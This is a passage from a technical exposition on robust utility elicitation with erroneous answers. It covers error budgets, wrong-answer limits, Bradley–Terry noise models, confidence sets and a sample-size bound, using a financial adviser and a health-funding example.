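where ε is the largest share of answers that may be wrong. If δ_k is 0, the first constraint enforces the client's answer and the second has no effect. If δ_k is 1, the answer is reversed.

For the client with utility A, allowing one of the two answers to be wrong gives worst-case values of 0.643 and 0.686. The worst case occurs when the second answer is discarded, which was in fact the wrong one, and the guarantee now covers the true function. The adviser didn't need to know how large the mistake was.

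But the utility functions that satisfy these constraints need not form a convex set. For example, if one of the two contradictory answers, u(0.3) ≥ 0.5 and u(0.5) ≤ 0.6, may be wrong, then utility B is allowed because it satisfies the first, and the straight line u(y) = y is allowed because it satisfies the second. Their average has u(0.3) = 0.45 and u(0.5) = 0.75, so it satisfies neither and is not allowed. Finding the worst case therefore takes a mixed-integer program. With 80 answers, of which up to eight may be wrong, there are more than 32 billion ways to choose the wrong ones. The adviser also can no longer use the linear-programming dual that turned the whole problem into a single maximisation.

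The sorting algorithm of Wu and colleagues for quasi-concave functions no longer works either. It can fix the worst-case values one at a time only because a single function attains all of them. In the example with pairs of scores, the client said that (1,9) and (9,1) are each at least as good as (3,3). Suppose one of these answers may be wrong. The function "first score minus 10" gives (1,9) its lowest possible value, −9, and violates only the first answer. Similarly, "second score minus 10" gives (9,1) the value −9 and violates only the second. No permitted function gives both pairs the value −9, because (3,3) is worth at least −7 and both answers would then be wrong. The lowest value of one prospect therefore depends on which answer has already been treated as wrong, so the algorithm can't fix the values separately.

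A shared error budget causes the same difficulty, but a separate allowance for each answer avoids it because one function still gives all the lowest values. The table compares an allowance of 0.5 points per answer with one permitted wrong answer.

| Option | Both answers correct | Each off by up to 0.5 | One answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| (8,2) | −7 | −7.5 | −8 |
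| (2,5) | −7.25 | −7.5 | −8 |

The last column is the same as before the client answered any questions, because allowing for even one mistake among so few answers removes everything the adviser had learned.

### Tests with an allowance for errors

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested these remedies on a problem in which public health officials divide a fund among eight projects. Each allocation is judged on two benefits, one for children's health and one for cancer care. In each question, the simulated officials compared a sure pair of benefits with a gamble between the worst and best pairs. If the officials' true utility function were known, the best allocation would have an expected utility of 0.3392. Without an allowance for error, the maximin rule guaranteed 0.3122 after about 25 questions, 0.3321 after about 100 and 0.3349 after about 225.

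The researchers then raised the total error budget from 0 to 1. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 is enough to cancel any single answer, or to allow an error of 0.01 in each of 100 answers. The guaranteed value fell as the budget grew, but they judged that their approximation still worked very well. In a second test, they allowed 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers to be wrong, which turned the search for the worst utility function into a mixed-integer program.

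To test the effect of misperceived outcomes, they shifted the first attribute of the sure options by between 0.01 and 0.1, leaving options at the edge of the range unchanged. They concluded that the model is stable when such shifts are small.

These tests mainly measure the cost of protection. They don't compare what officials who make frequent mistakes would gain from each remedy.

### Treating answers as random

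With an error budget or a limit on wrong answers, the adviser has to decide in advance how much error to allow. A model of how mistakes arise lets the answers themselves help with this. Like Sauré and Vielma, Chen and Liu use a version of the Bradley–Terry model, here with expected utilities. The client chooses W over Y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / σ))

The value of σ is small for a careful client and large for one who chooses almost at random. With σ = 0.1, a client for whom u(0.3) = 0.6 chooses a sure 0.3 over the coin flip 73% of the time. If u(0.3) is only 0.45, the client still chooses the sure 0.3 38% of the time.

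A Bayesian would combine this model with a prior. An adviser without a prior can build a confidence set, which excludes only the utility functions that make the observed answers very unlikely. Suppose the adviser knows that σ is 0.1 and asks the person to choose between a sure 0.3 and the coin flip on several occasions, with the number fixed beforehand. The adviser excludes any value of u(0.3) that gives less than a 5% chance of at least as many choices of the sure amount as the person made.

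| Answers in favour of the sure 0.3 | Lowest u(0.3) in the set | Gamble's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.446 | 0.673 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.497 | 0.685 |

A single answer adds nothing to the guarantee, because even a client who is indifferent to risk would give it 12% of the time. After eight such answers out of ten, the guarantee is almost as high as if one answer were known to be correct.

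This procedure produces a set that contains the true utility function at least 95% of the time. When the set does contain it, the worst-case values are valid for every option at once, so the guarantee also covers whichever option the adviser picks after seeing the answers. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a client who remembers the first answer and repeats it gives the adviser much less information than the table indicates.

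With many different questions, the adviser can compare utility functions by their log-likelihood. If C_k is the lottery the client chose in question k and R_k the one the client rejected, this is

ℓ(u, σ) = −Σ_k log(1 + exp(−(E[u(C_k)] − E[u(R_k)]) / σ))

Chen and Liu find the increasing, concave, slope-limited function u and the value of σ that maximize the likelihood. They solve for u/σ instead of u and σ separately, which makes the problem a convex program. For a fixed σ, the functions whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance of the maximum also form a convex set, so a worst-case adviser can use them without integer variables.

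The estimate of σ can be unreliable when there are few answers. If some utility function fits every answer, with a strict preference in at least one, the likelihood is highest when σ is as small as the adviser allows, so a client who doesn't contradict herself in a short interview will look almost infallible. But for the client who gave the two contradictory answers about 0.3 and 0.5, the best explanation under this model is that both choices were random. Chen and Liu show that this happens when no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. Here the rejected lotteries have the higher total, by at least 0.014, under every permitted function, although an error budget of 0.043 was enough to reconcile the answers.

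### How many noisy answers does a guarantee need?

Chen and Liu also prove a bound on the error of their estimate. Let N be the number of listed outcomes, θ the list of their utilities divided by σ, and r = N − 1 the number of unknowns. If the questions are varied enough to determine all the unknowns, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ 2 √[(r + 2√(r log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) / (ω²λK)]

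The left side is the distance between the estimated and true lists. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the questions. It measures how well the questions cover the combination of utilities they cover worst. The number ω is 1/(2 + 2exp(2c)), where c is an upper limit on 1/σ.

The stated probability holds only if the client chooses according to the model, with independent and identically distributed errors, and the true utility function is increasing, concave and within the slope limit, with σ at least 1/c. An adviser can then keep every list within this distance of the estimate and apply the maximin rule. Before comparing values, the adviser should rescale each function so that u(1) = 1. Otherwise the lowest values of u/σ will tend to come from clients with a large σ, who make more mistakes but aren't any worse off.

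The bound shows how the error shrinks, but it is far too loose to be useful in an interview. Suppose the only outcomes are 0, 0.3 and 1, and that half the questions compare 0.3 with 0 while the other half compare 1 with 0. Suppose also that σ is at least 0.5, so that even a choice between 1 and 0 is wrong at least 12% of the time. If the entries of θ lie between 0 and 2, the formula requires about 1.3 million answers to guarantee an error below 1 with 95% probability.

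Part of this comes from a loose bound in the proof, which allows two expected utilities divided by σ to differ by up to 2c. Both lie between 0 and c, so they can differ by at most c, and using that limit reduces the number to about 29,000. For a more careful client, c is larger and the formula requires even more answers, although such a client is easier to learn from.

The bound's dependence on K and λ is more useful. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, whereas a single answer from a client who never errs can halve the range of one utility. More varied questions also help, by increasing λ, so Chen and Liu suggest using the bound to design questionnaires. In their simulations, adding assumptions about the shape of utility makes the estimates more accurate than using the choices alone. For the final recommendation, they maximise expected utility under the fitted function instead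 of taking a worst case over a set. They prove that this is robust to response and estimation errors in a probabilistic sense.

### Errors in the data about outcomes

Even if every answer is correct, the adviser's data on investment returns may contain errors. An estimate is qualitatively robust in Frank Hampel's sense if small changes in the distribution of the data have little effect on the distribution of the estimate. Wu and Xu report that Shaoyan Guo and Huifu Xu derived a quantitative form of this robustness for models that take the worst case over preferences.

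Such a result is possible because the slope of utility is limited. If every recorded return is wrong by at most 0.01 and the slope is at most 2, no option's expected utility can change by more than 0.02 under any function in the set, so neither can its worst-case value. Without a slope limit, a tiny error in a return near 0 could have a large effect.

The number of recorded scenarios also matters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested samples of different sizes in the health-funding problem, running 20 simulations for each. With 400 scenarios, the computed values were close to the true optimum.

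A yes-or-no answer can't change by a small amount in this way. If the client had preferred the coin flip to the sure 0.3, even slightly, the adviser would have concluded that u(0.3) is at most 0.5, and the gamble's worst-case value would have been 0.64 instead of 0.686.
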